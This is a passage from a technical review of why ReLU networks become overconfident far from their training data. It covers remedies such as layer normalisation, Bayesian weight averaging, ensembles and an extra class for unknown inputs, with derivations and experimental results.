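If the normalisation comes later in the network, the cancellation is only approximate. Suppose it sits just before the second ReLU, and both layers have biases of variance 1. The first layer's part of K(x, x) is then proportional to (|x|² + 1)/(|x|² + 2), which rises from one half at the origin towards 1. In general, as Ziomek and colleagues show, each earlier layer contributes a ratio of two quantities that grow at the same rate, so K(x, x) tends to a constant that is the same in every direction. (Their appendix makes a slip in the derivative of the normalisation, where it treats a matrix of rank one as a multiple of the identity. The factor 1/s, on which the cancellation depends, is correct.)

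The theorem also holds for activations that are homogeneous only in the limit of large inputs, such as the GELU. If a network begins with a linear layer followed directly by layer normalisation, K(x, x) is exactly constant for almost any architecture after that, including one with convolutions or attention.

The earlier one-point example, with label 1 at x = 0, shows the effect on a prediction. Dividing out the length gives

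f(x) = [1 − arctan(|x|)/π + |x|/(2π)] / √(1 + x²).

With layer normalisation, the network predicts 0.211 at x = 10 and 0.164 at x = 100, compared with 16.4 at x = 100 without it. As x grows, the angle between (x, 1) and (0, 1) approaches a right angle, so the prediction approaches half the kernel value of two inputs at right angles. This limit is 1/(2π), or about 0.159, which differs from both zero and the only label in the data.

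### The bound on the output

A bound on K(x, x) becomes a bound on predictions through the RKHS inequality |f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖√K(x, x). The fitted function is f = Σᵢ αᵢK(·, xᵢ) with α = K⁻¹y, so its squared norm is αᵀKα = yᵀK⁻¹y. Therefore

|f(x)| ≤ √K(x, x) · √(yᵀK⁻¹y).

Let C be the largest value of K(x, x), λ the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix on the n training inputs, and M the largest absolute label. Since yᵀK⁻¹y is at most |y|²/λ, and |y|² is at most nM²,

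|f(x)| ≤ M√(Cn/λ).

Ziomek and colleagues print a different bound, n√(CM/λ). It fails for large labels because it grows with the square root of M, while doubling all labels doubles every prediction of kernel regression. For example, with a single training point of label 100 and K(x, x) = C everywhere, λ equals C and the printed bound is 10, but the network predicts 100 at the training point. The error comes from bounding |y|² by nM instead of nM². The printed bound is still valid whenever M is no larger than n, and the error does not affect the conclusion that a finite bound exists.

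In the example with label +1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), normalising the inputs gives C = 2 and λ = 1.682, so the bound is 1.54. The largest prediction in any direction is about 1.05.

The bound can also be large, because λ is small when two training inputs are nearly identical under the kernel. For example, if a network with biases takes a one-dimensional input and the training labels are 1 at x = 10 and −1 at x = 11, the enlarged inputs are only half a degree apart and λ is 0.0029, so the bound is 37. The prediction itself reaches about 4 near x = 0.6, four times the size of either label.

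The theorem has two limitations that matter for real networks. It bounds the average over initialisations, so an individual network can exceed the bound. In the two-point example, the slope at 30° from the first axis varied between initialisations with a standard deviation of 0.32. With normalisation, the prediction varies by that amount at every distance. The infinite-width limit also applies to only one input at a time. Ziomek and colleagues' argument for inputs of any length requires a width that grows with the square of the activations' size, so no single width is enough for all distances.

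### Weights that fit the data and still blow up

Ziomek and colleagues show that the bound cannot be proved from the architecture alone, without the kernel. They construct weights that fit the training data perfectly but make the normalisation almost irrelevant.

A small version has one input x, the target y = x and training points at −1 and 1. Feed the normalisation four values: 1/ε, x, −x and −1/ε, where ε is a small positive number chosen by hand. Their mean is zero, and for moderate x the two constants dominate their standard deviation, so the operation divides by nearly the same number for every input. The next layer can undo the division, using max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. The output is

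f(x) = x · √((1 + ε²)/(1 + ε²x²)),

which passes exactly through both training points. With ε = 0.001 it is 99.5 at x = 100 and 995 at x = 10,000, and it levels off near 1,000. A smaller ε postpones the levelling off as far as one likes.

Each of these networks has bounded predictions, but no single bound holds for all of them. Gradient descent from an ordinary random start is unlikely to reach their weights, which include biases of 1,000 and output weights of about 700. Kernel regression instead finds the solution nearest to the start. Many sets of weights fit the data, so the guarantee depends on which set training reaches.

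### Experiments with finite networks

Ziomek and colleagues tested ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, placing normalisation before both hidden layers, before only one, or nowhere. They first fitted a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, each with 100 training points and five random starts. Outside the training range, the predictions of the networks without normalisation continued the local trend in a straight line, while those of all the normalised networks quickly levelled off. The position of the normalisation made little difference. On the straight-line data, only the unnormalised networks extrapolated correctly, and the researchers say that a bounded extrapolation need not be correct.

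They also plotted the tangent kernel of untrained networks for pairs of inputs between −25 and 25. The values kept rising with the size of the inputs in networks without normalisation, but formed a chessboard pattern in networks with it, high for inputs of the same sign and low for inputs of opposite sign. The formula predicts this pattern because (25, 1) and (−25, 1) point in almost opposite directions, for which κ is close to zero.

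The protein experiment used 45,730 proteins, each described by nine physical and chemical features. The task was to predict the root mean square deviation of atomic distances, a measure of structural similarity. The networks trained on 90% of the proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms. The other 10% served as an in-range test, and the roughly 1,100 larger proteins served as an out-of-range test. The comparison included XGBoost, a widely used program that adds up the predictions of many decision trees. The table gives the mean R² over ten random starts. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

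| Method | R² in range | R² on larger proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before every hidden layer | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Before the first only | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Before the second only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| No normalisation | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| XGBoost | 0.61 | 0.27 |

The difference between 0.50 and 0.31 is far larger than the confidence intervals of about 0.02. The unnormalised networks made more extreme predictions on large proteins, and their errors rose fastest with surface area. But XGBoost did worst on the larger proteins, even though its predictions are always bounded, because a sum of decision trees is constant beyond its outermost splits. Boundedness alone therefore can't explain the improvement, and the shape of the fit just outside the training range must matter too.

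The third experiment predicted people's ages from more than 20,000 photographs of faces. A fixed, pretrained image network turned each photograph into features, and the same small networks learned to predict age from those features. The training photographs were labelled White, Black, Asian or Indian, and the out-of-range test used photographs labelled "Others". Over 250 random starts, the network with normalisation before the first hidden layer had a mean R² of 0.68 in range and 0.47 on the "Others" photographs. With normalisation before both hidden layers, the means were 0.66 and 0.42. Ziomek and colleagues report that the network without normalisation did clearly worse than all the normalised ones. Some of the versions used different learning rates, but the network without normalisation used the same rate as the one with normalisation before the first layer. The "Others" photographs are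 unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size, so the theorem about distant inputs doesn't explain the result.

### Bounded predictions can still be certain

In the two-point example without biases, normalising the inputs makes the prediction at (t, 0) equal to 1 for every positive t. If we treat the prediction as the difference between two logits, the confidence is 73% both at the training point and a million times further from the origin, and it never exceeds 74% in any direction. At (0, −t), where the training data provide almost no evidence, the prediction stays at 0.189 and the confidence at 55%.

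Those figures are modest because of the choice of labels. With labels of ±10, every prediction is ten times as large but still bounded, and the confidence is 99.995% at every distance along the first axis and 87% straight down.

With cross-entropy training, normalisation also stops confidence from rising with distance but doesn't make it fall. The two training inputs already have length 1, so normalisation leaves their kernel matrix and the logits at the training points unchanged. With 90% labels, confidence is now 90% along the whole ray, instead of rising to 98.8% at twice the distance. With hard labels, no penalty and training stopped at time 1,000, it is 99.94% along the whole ray.

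Biases let the prediction vary with distance, though not necessarily by much. If a normalised network with one input is trained on labels −1 at x = −1 and 1 at x = 1, its prediction falls from 1 at x = 1 towards 0.841 as x increases, and its confidence falls from 73% towards 70%. The confidence of a radial basis function network would return to 50%, because its kernel values fall to zero far from the data. The normalised kernel is also bounded, but its values depend on the angle between the enlarged inputs. As an input moves away from the data, this angle approaches a limit that may be small, so a distant input can remain very similar to a training example.

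Normalisation can make predictions change more sharply near the origin. Without biases, the normalised two-point network predicts 1 at (0.001, 0) and −1 at (0, 0.001), because normalisation enlarges tiny inputs just as it shrinks huge ones. Biases, or the constant ε, limit this enlargement. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that each normalisation layer reduces a network's Lipschitz constant when the variance of the layer's input is large.

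### What this suggests for transformers

Baroni, Khara and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, call layer-wise normalisation an essential component of virtually all transformer-based language models, although they also removed it from GPT-2 family models after training. Because normalisation is so common in transformers, one might expect them to avoid unbounded predictions.

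This is often easy to confirm for a fixed model. Many language models normalise the last hidden vector just before the matrix that produces the logits. Ignoring the gain and shift, a vector of 768 entries then has length √768, or about 27.7, so if each class has an output weight vector of length 1, no two logits can differ by more than about 55. Predictions within this bound can still be very confident. If one logit exceeds each of 50,000 others by 20, its class gets a probability of 99.99%.

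Training can raise the limit further, because the output weights come after the last normalisation. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) reports that logits in large language models often diverge towards the end of pretraining. The researchers trace this instability to the geometry of the output weight vectors and propose centring the vectors as a remedy.

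A language model also cannot receive an input far along a ray in the usual way, because its inputs are sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed list, and each token has a fixed vector. An input can more realistically leave the training range by being unusually long. Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found that the output of attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, varies less as sequences get longer. In their experiments on two simple lookup tasks, layer normalisation after attention reduced this shift but did not eliminate it, and the reduction improved results on long sequences.

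The theorems of Ziomek and colleagues do not cover most transformers as people build and train them. The version for general architectures requires a linear layer followed directly by a normalisation that the whole signal passes through. In many transformers, the first normalisation feeds attention, while the unnormalised signal bypasses both through a skip connection. The version that allows normalisation anywhere assumes fully connected layers. Both versions assume squared error and a fixed kernel, whereas language models train on cross-entropy and learn features.

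Related work fills only part of the gap. *Beyond ReLU* (2025) sketches without proof how to extend its theory of wide-network kernels to residual layers and to RMSNorm, a common variant of layer normalisation that divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses optimal control theory to bound the growth of hidden states in trained transformers for different placements of the normalisation. These bounds limit the size of the hidden states but not the model's confidence.

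A network can also limit the signal without normalising it. In *Transformers without Normalization* (2025), large transformers worked well with a scaled tanh in place of layer normalisation. Tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Ziomek and colleagues speculate that this works because each unit's value in a very wide normalised layer follows a similar curve along a ray, like x/√(x² + 1), which also levels off.

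## Averaging over weights, and adding a class for the unknown

Layer normalisation keeps predictions bounded but does not make confidence fall with distance. Another approach keeps the ReLU network but averages its predictions over many sets of weights. Many sets fit the same training data, but their predictions disagree far from those data. In *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) argue that using only one set, which ignores this disagreement, is the primary cause of certainty far from the data. They average over a Gaussian distribution on the weights. With two classes, confidence along a ray then approaches a limit below 1.

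### Averaging a sigmoid over uncertain weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one value for each. The distribution before training is the prior. The distribution after training, the posterior, is the prior multiplied by the probability of the training labels under each set of weights, then rescaled. With two classes, the network's predicted probability is the average of sigmoid(f(x; θ)) over the posterior, where θ is the weights and f is the difference between the two logits. This average has no exact formula, but an approximation from the early 1990s takes three steps.

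Suppose the weights are Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Near μ the network is roughly linear in its weights, so the logit difference at x is roughly Gaussian too. Its mean is m = f(x; μ) and its variance is v = dᵀΣd, where d is the gradient of f with respect to the weights.

Second, we replace sigmoid(a) with Φ(λa), where Φ(s) is the probability that a standard normal number N lies below s. The two curves have the same slope at zero if λ/√(2π) = 1/4, which means λ² = π/8.

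Third, average Φ(λa) over the Gaussian a. The result is the probability that N − λa is negative. Since N − λa is normal with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²v, this probability is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²v)). Turning Φ back into a sigmoid gives a predicted probability of sigmoid(z), with

z = m / √(1 + (π/8)v).

For m = 4, the confidence is 98.2% when the variance is 0 and 85.8% when it is 10. Because z always has the same sign as m, averaging lowers confidence without changing the predicted class.

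### Why confidence stops short of certainty

Far along a ray, the network with weights μ is in its last linear region, and m grows like st for some slope s. The gradient d also grows in proportion to t there, so v grows like qt² for some constant q. The 1 under the root soon ceases to matter, and

|z| → |s| / √(πq/8) ≈ 1.6·|s|/√q.

Here √q is the standard deviation of the slope, so the limiting confidence depends only on how many standard deviations the slope is from zero. One standard deviation gives 83%, two give 96% and three give 99.2%, so the limit can be high even though it is below 1.

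Kristiadi and colleagues prove two versions. If all weights are uncertain, the limit of |z| is at most

‖u‖ / (s_min(J)·√((π/8)·λ_min(Σ))),

where u is the vector of slopes in the last region, J holds the derivatives of u with respect to the weights, s_min is the smallest singular value and λ_min the smallest eigenvalue. The bound is useful only if both of these are positive. In the second version, only the output weights are uncertain. The hidden activations still grow linearly along the ray, so the same argument applies, and the bound simplifies to ‖μ‖/√((π/8)·λ_min(Σ)), where μ is now the mean of the output weights. Treating a single layer as uncertain is thus enough to rule out certainty, at least for two classes and under the approximation above.

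### How much variance the data leave

A Laplace approximation supplies the Gaussian without retraining. It centres the Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its covariance to

Σ = (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss (summed over examples) and σ₀² is the variance of the prior. In a direction where H has eigenvalue h, the variance of the weights is σ₀²/(1 + σ₀²h).

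Take a single output weight with trained value 2 and h = 3, acting on an activation that grows with t. With σ₀² = 1 the weight has variance 0.25, so its value is four standard deviations from zero and the limiting confidence is 99.8%. Raising σ₀² without limit only increases the variance to 1/3 and reduces the limiting confidence to 99.6%. In a direction that the data leave unconstrained, h is zero and the variance is σ₀² itself, which can be as large as one likes. (The bound that Kristiadi and colleagues print for very large σ₀² multiplies by the largest eigenvalue of H where their proof divides by it.)

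A large σ₀² also lowers confidence on ordinary inputs, so Kristiadi and colleagues chose the value that best combined accurate probabilities on held-out images with high-entropy predictions on uniform noise. They first tested the last-layer version on pairs of easily confused classes from each dataset, using noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. An ordinary network's mean confidence on this noise was between 98.8% and 100%. The Laplace approximation reduced it to 67.5% on MNIST and to between 50.6% and 53.5% on the other three datasets. Confidence on test images also fell, for example from 99.9% to 79.4% on the MNIST pair.

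The next table shows their results for all classes, with the noise multiplied by 2,000. Each cell gives mean confidence on real test images, then on the noise. The all-layer version approximates the covariance within each layer by a product of two smaller matrices.

| Training data | Single weights (%) | Last-layer Laplace (%) | All-layer Laplace (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2 / 100.0 | 98.4 / 99.9 | 92.9 / 55.6 |
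| CIFAR-10 | 97.1 / 98.7 | 92.8 / 17.4 | 86.5 / 61.8 |
| SVHN | 98.5 / 98.7 | 93.2 / 27.5 | 90.8 / 62.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.2 / 99.5 | 74.6 / 5.9 | 73.4 / 37.1 |

The last-layer version brings confidence close to chance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but leaves it at 99.9% on MNIST, higher than on genuine digits. The theorems cover only two classes, and even for two classes they would allow confidence this high. However, the last-layer version adds little prediction time. It took 1.7 seconds on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer version. It can also be added to a network trained with ACET or outlier exposure.

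### Variance that grows with the cube of the distance

Confidence approaches a limit above chance because the mean and the standard deviation both grow in proportion to t. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, make the standard deviation grow faster. They leave the trained network unchanged and add a random function with mean zero, built from infinitely many ReLU units.

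In one dimension, place units max(0, x − c) at evenly spaced points c from 0 to infinity, each with an independent random output weight. At input x only the units with c below x are on. As the spacing shrinks, with the variance of each weight shrinking in proportion, the sum of their variances becomes an integral:

variance at x = σ² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = σ²x³/3.

A finite number of units gives only quadratic growth, because no unit switches on beyond the last kink. An infinitely wide network with ordinary random weights also gives quadratic growth. Although it has infinitely many kinks, units whose kinks lie far out are rare and have small slopes.

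Mirror-image units cover negative x, and with several inputs the method averages the variances over the coordinates. The t³ term under the square root makes z shrink like 1/√t as t grows. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that every class probability then tends to 1/C, for any number of classes C and any nonzero direction. The proof again assumes the linear approximation, along with a multi-class form of the formula for z. If the slope has mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the unmodified Bayesian network's confidence approaches 83% as t grows. Adding a variance of 0.01t³ lowers the confidence to 76% at t = 100, 54% at t = 10,000 and 50.4% at t = 1,000,000.

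The added variance is close to zero near the origin, so the network's predictions on its training data barely change, provided the user has centred and scaled the data. The variance grows with distance from the origin, regardless of where the training points lie. If the data leave a gap near the origin, the added function therefore adds almost no uncertainty there.

To affect ordinary images, the method also places such units on the network's hidden activations. Kristiadi and colleagues set a confidence threshold that 95% of genuine test images pass and measured the share of foreign images that also pass. Adding the method to last-layer Laplace lowered that share, averaged over five foreign datasets, from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST but only from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10. These figures come from tuning the added variance on noise images, which made the probabilities on genuine images slightly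 less accurate.

### The Gaussian process of an infinitely wide network

For an infinitely wide network, the Gaussian process with the neural tangent kernel K gives a mean prediction and a variance, K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x). If the network has no biases, K(tx, tx) = t²K(x, x), so the mean grows like t and the variance like t², as in a finite Bayesian network.

Ordinary training does not sample from this process, because the random initial function has only the last-layer kernel as its covariance. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) supplies the missing covariance by adding to each network a random function that stays fixed during training, δ(x) = ⟨∇f(x; θ₀), θ*⟩. Here θ* is a fresh random weight vector with its last-layer entries set to zero. In the infinite-width limit, each network trained with squared error is then an exact sample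 from the conditioned process.

In the two-point example, with label +1 at (1, 0) and −1 at (0, 1), the process has mean 0.393t and variance 0.474t² at 30° above the horizontal axis. The confidence there is 58.9% at t = 1 and 70.8% at t = 10, and it approaches 71.3% as t grows. These confidence figures are illustrative, because they treat a squared-error prediction as the difference between two logits.

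| Direction of the ray | Mean slope | Standard deviation of slope | Limit of confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (through a training point) | 1.000 | 0 | 100 |
| 10° | 0.838 | 0.380 | 97.1 |
| 30° | 0.393 | 0.688 | 71.3 |
| 90° below the axis | 0.189 | 1.396 | 55.4 |

A single network with the mean slope would become certain in all four directions. The process stays near 50% straight down, where the data say almost nothing. (Without the approximation the limit at 30° is 71.6%, which is the probability that a slope drawn from the process is positive.)

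On the ray through (1, 0), however, confidence still tends to 1. By homogeneity, scaling an input only scales the output, so an exact label at (1, 0) fixes the prediction along the whole ray and leaves no variance. Allowing for label noise with variance 0.1 lowers the limit only to 99.2%. With biases, the limit on the same ray is about 73%, because homogeneity no longer applies along it. Once a constant 1 is added to each input as an extra coordinate, (t, 0, 1) is no longer a multiple of (1, 0, 1).

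A recent proposal for finite networks has the same exception. Miani (2026), in *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong*, gives the weights unit variance in every direction that leaves the training outputs unchanged and zero variance in all others. For a linearised two-class network, the output variance is again K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x), with the tangent kernel at the trained weights. Without biases, this variance is therefore zero on a ray through a training point. Miani reports state-of-the-art calibration for large models, but writes that the computation required still prevents widespread use of Bayesian methods. The Laplace approximation is known to fit the training data poorly, which the thesis attributes to a mismatch between the shape of the Gaussian and the directions in which the weights can move without changing the function.

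### Uncertainty that settles at a fixed level

Ulmer and Cinà prove that common uncertainty measures approach fixed values as one feature grows, and conclude from this that such measures cannot reliably detect inputs unlike the training data. Their results are compatible with those that support averaging over weights, although the two seem to conflict.

Under their conditions, the softmax of every network in the collection saturates as the feature grows, so an uncertainty measure built from finitely many such networks also levels off. Kristiadi and colleagues also find that confidence settles at a fixed level, which is below 1 when the distribution over the weights is Gaussian.

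Detection depends on whether confidence on unfamiliar inputs differs from confidence on familiar ones. For CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace gave 17.4% confidence on scaled noise and 92.8% on genuine images, and a threshold between these values separates the two almost perfectly. On MNIST, the noise received more confidence than the digits, so a threshold fails. Ulmer and Cinà's theorem covers both cases, but their conclusion is right only for MNIST. They also list the Bayesian approach among possible remedies.

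The number of networks averaged also matters, because a few sampled networks may all have slopes of the same sign, even though the Gaussian gives some probability to every slope. In the 10° direction of the two-point example, 98.6% of the slopes drawn from the Gaussian process are positive. Five networks drawn from it all predict the first class about 93% of the time, and their average confidence then approaches 100% far from the data.

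Ulmer and Cinà plotted uncertainty on a toy problem with two interleaved half-moons. An ordinary ensemble and a network with random dropout showed large open regions of constant certainty. These regions were less apparent in an anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ. But the plots for the two ensembles used different uncertainty measures, so they are weak evidence that anchoring helps.

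These limits can matter at realistic distances. In the work on predicting Alzheimer's disease from scans and dates, Hoffmann and Klein found that their Bayesian model reached its limiting distribution within a few years after the patient's earlier records.

### What deep ensembles disagree about

A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starts and averages their predictions. In the infinite-width limit with squared error, the variance among its members has a closed form. Write q = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹ for the weights that kernel regression gives to the training labels, and K₀ for the covariance of the untrained outputs. Then

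variance = K₀(x, x) + qK₀qᵀ − 2q·k₀(x),

where K₀ in the middle term is the matrix over the training inputs and k₀(x) lists the covariances between those inputs and x. This measures how much of the random initial function survives training. In the two-point example, its square root at 30° is the 0.32 per unit of distance already calculated, less than half the 0.688 of the Gaussian process. The average of a very large ensemble therefore tends to 89% instead of 71.6%. He and colleagues prove in general that their corrected ensembles make more cautious predictions than ordinary ones in this limit.

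Finite networks have a second source of disagreement, because the kernel itself varies with the random initialization. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald) calculates that the variance from this source shrinks in proportion to 1/width. On a toy problem with star-shaped data, the variance from the initial function followed the distance to the data, while the variance from the kernel followed the angle.

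They then removed one source of noise at a time. Subtracting each network's initial function leaves only the kernel noise. Starting every network from the same weights and adding a different random function to each leaves only the function noise. To test how well the variance separates genuine images from foreign ones, they measured how often a foreign image had the higher variance. For fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST and tested against pictures of clothing, this happened 97.4% of the time with the ordinary ensemble, 92.4% with kernel noise only and 98.8% with function noise only.

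In convolutional networks trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, kernel noise alone did best against house numbers (56.2%, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary ensemble) but worst against photographs of scenes. For a large modern network trained with cross-entropy, the differences were under one percentage point. These tests all used unfamiliar inputs of ordinary size. Far along a ray, the output of each ensemble member without biases grows in proportion to t, so both kinds of variance grow like t² and neither can bring confidence down to chance.

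### A class whose logit outgrows the rest

Rashid and colleagues keep a single set of weights and add a class for unknown inputs. An ordinary extra class does not solve the problem, because its logit also grows linearly and may lose to another class. In their method, called PreLoad, the extra logit is

Σⱼ wⱼ gⱼ(x)² + b,

where the gⱼ are the activations of the last hidden layer and every wⱼ is positive. Along a ray these activations grow in proportion to t, so the extra logit grows like t² and overtakes all the others.

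Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of an original class can never tend to 1, whatever network produces the activations. For ReLU networks, the probability of the extra class tends to 1 along almost every ray, apart from directions in which the activations stay constant. The classifier therefore still becomes certain far from the data, but it predicts "unknown".

Before the crossover, confidence in an original class can still rise. Suppose one activation g grows with distance, two classes have logits 2g and 0, and the extra class has logit 0.1g² − 5. Confidence in the first class is 99.7% at g = 3 and over 99.999% at g = 10. The extra class becomes the most likely only at about g = 22, and by g = 25 confidence in the first class has fallen to 0.06%. The theorem does not specify where the crossover lies, but training the network to assign 300,000 miscellaneous photographs to the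 extra class helps bring it closer.

Rashid and colleagues scaled noise by 10,000 and again set the threshold so that 95% of genuine images passed. Ordinary networks accepted at least 99.4% of the noise on all five datasets, and PreLoad accepted none. A plain extra class without the squares was erratic, and on MNIST it accepted no noise scaled from the origin but 99.9% of noise shifted in a random direction. The squares made little difference on foreign images of ordinary size. For CIFAR-10, PreLoad accepted 6.0% of them, the plain extra class 5.7% and an ordinary network 51.1%. Most of the improvement over the ordinary network must therefore come from the training photographs rather than the quadratic growth.

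### Evidence that vanishes with distance

A classifier can also estimate how much training data lies near an input and trust its own output accordingly. *Natural Posterior Network* (2021) does this with three parts. A ReLU network maps the input to a short vector, a second part predicts from that vector, and a density model estimates how common such vectors are in the training data. The density, multiplied by a fixed budget, gives a number n that acts as a count of relevant observations. The final prediction is a weighted average,

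(n₀·prior + n·prediction) / (n₀ + n),

where n₀ is the weight of a prior that the user chooses. With two equally likely classes, n₀ = 2 and a predicted probability of 99%, the result is 98.0% for n = 98 and 50.5% for n = 0.02.

*Natural Posterior Network* proves that n tends to zero along almost every ray. The proof uses the convexity argument to reach the opposite conclusion. In the last linear region, the vector is tVx + a, and its length grows without limit unless Vx is zero. A probability density with bounded derivatives must tend to zero at infinity, although for some densities this holds only outside a set of distances that makes up a vanishing share of the ray. This exception doesn't apply to Gaussian mixtures or to the radial flows used in the experiments.

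*PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to predicting how switching a gene on or off changes the activity of other genes in a cell. If the gene is unlike any in the training data, the evidence score is low and the prediction reverts to that for an untreated cell. Such a prediction can also mean that the gene has little effect, but the evidence score distinguishes the two cases. Discarding predictions with low scores raised accuracy by more than 3% over comparable methods.

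A guarantee that holds far from the data may not hold near them. Rashid and colleagues also tested a method that fits a mixture of Gaussians to the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier. It rejected all of the scaled noise, as PreLoad did, but for CIFAR-10 it accepted 38.0% of foreign images of ordinary size. A density model can only separate inputs that the network maps to different places, and training for classification does little to make the network map foreign images away from genuine ones.

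## Experiments in which unfamiliar inputs make networks more cautious

Networks are not always overconfident on unfamiliar inputs, even without averaging over weights or adding a class for the unknown. When an input has ordinary size but is unlike the training data, such as a sketch given to a network trained on photographs, the network often becomes less confident. Kang and colleagues collected broad evidence for this in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2024). They propose that predictions drift towards a constant as inputs become less like the training data, and that this constant is close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input.

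### The best constant guess

For a loss ℓ and training labels y₁, …, y_N, the best constant guess is the fixed output c that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(c, yᵢ).

With cross-entropy, the best constant prediction is the class frequencies. On unfamiliar inputs, a network trained on 700 cats and 300 dogs should therefore drift towards 70% cat and 30% dog, and one trained on ten equally common classes towards 10% for each. With squared error, the best constant is the average label. Some regression networks output both a mean and a standard deviation, and train on the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which penalises errors in both. Their best constant is the mean and standard deviation of all the training labels, which is a very wide prediction.

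The drift makes a network visibly cautious only under some losses. An age predictor trained with squared error would give the average age for every unrecognisable face, with no sign that anything was wrong. Rocha and colleagues consider this more dangerous in some respects than runaway growth, because people are less likely to question a plausible value than an absurd one.

### Eight datasets and three losses

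Kang and colleagues trained on eight datasets and tested each network on inputs that differed from its training data in a known way.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Corrupted versions of the photographs | ResNet-20 |
| ImageNet photographs, 200 classes | Sketches and artistic renditions | ResNet-50 |
| OfficeHome product pictures | Ordinary photographs, clip art and art | ResNet-50 |
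| BREEDS, 17 classes of living things | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet-18 |
| BREEDS, 26 classes of objects | New subclasses of the same classes | ResNet-18 |
| Images of skin lesions | Patients from other countries | ResNet-34 |
| Faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces | VGG-style |
| Amazon reviews | Reviews by other users | DistilBERT |

ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional image networks, and DistilBERT is a small transformer for text. The classifiers used cross-entropy loss, the skin and face networks used the Gaussian loss, and a third group used squared error to predict the reward for each possible answer.

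To score how unfamiliar a set of images was, the researchers passed it and the training images through a separate pretrained network and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The score is the average probability that the classifier assigns to the correct set for the unfamiliar images. It is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. The researchers then measured how far the tested networks' predictions were from the best constant guess, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) or, for rewards, the squared distance. The predictions moved closer to the constant as the score rose, for all three losses and for both images and text.

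When Kang and colleagues rotated digits or added noise to photographs, the variance predicted by the Gaussian networks rose towards its best constant value. This rules out the explanation that the networks' outputs merely shrink towards zero. With balanced classes and cross-entropy, shrinking towards zero would look the same as moving towards the best constant prediction, because equal logits give equal probabilities.

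The evidence is much weaker for transformers than for convolutional networks. The Amazon reviews were the only text dataset and the only one used to test a transformer. To strengthen the shift, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers are usually less confident when they are wrong, so these predictions would probably have been closer to the constant even without a shift. The researchers also acknowledge that a test set made up of one easily recognised subset of the training data would get a high unfamiliarity score, although the network would handle it well.

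### Why the input loses its influence

A layer multiplies its input features φ by a weight matrix W and adds biases b. The features of training images mostly lie along a few directions, and after training W responds mainly to those directions. Suppose a layer passes on only the first of two features. If a training image has the feature vector (5, 0.5) and an unfamiliar image has (1, 4.9), the two vectors have almost the same length, but the signal is 5 for the training image and only 1 for the unfamiliar one.

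If the same thing happens in several layers, the losses compound. A signal that keeps 80% of its strength at each layer, relative to a training image, falls to 33% after five layers and 11% after ten. The biases stay the same because they do not depend on the input, so they determine more of the output as the signal weakens.

Kang and colleagues checked each step on a small digit classifier and a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. As they increased the rotation or noise, the squared length of Wφ in the later layers fell relative to its value for training images, and a smaller share of φ lay in the directions that W amplifies most. When they set the signal entering one of the last layers to zero, so that only the biases contributed, the output was close to the best constant guess for both cross-entropy and squared error. They found the same trends in an ImageNet network, and in small networks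 with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

### A theorem for deep networks without biases

The paper's theory covers two-class ReLU networks with L layers and no biases, and inputs of length at most 1. Training minimises the exponential loss exp(−y f(x)), with labels y = ±1 and infinitesimally small steps. Earlier work showed that the weights then grow in a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of minimising the norm of the weights while keeping y f(x) at least 1 at every training point. In deep, wide networks, the weight matrices that solve this problem are close to rank one, so each layer responds to little more than a single direction.

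The theorem concerns inputs whose features miss that direction. If their component along it in some layer is at most ε on average, then the average size of the output is at most about

C₀ (ε + C^(1/L) √((L + 1)/L)),

where C is a constant and C₀ bounds the product of the layers' norms. This bound is less informative than it looks. As L grows, it tends to C₀(ε + 1), but every input of length at most 1 already has an output no larger than C₀. The proof contains a sharper term, √(C^(2/L)(L + 1)/L − 1), which the last step replaces by a larger one without the −1. With C = 1, the sharper term is 0.32 for ten layers and 0.10 for a hundred, so it does support the claim that outputs collapse in deep networks, though slowly.

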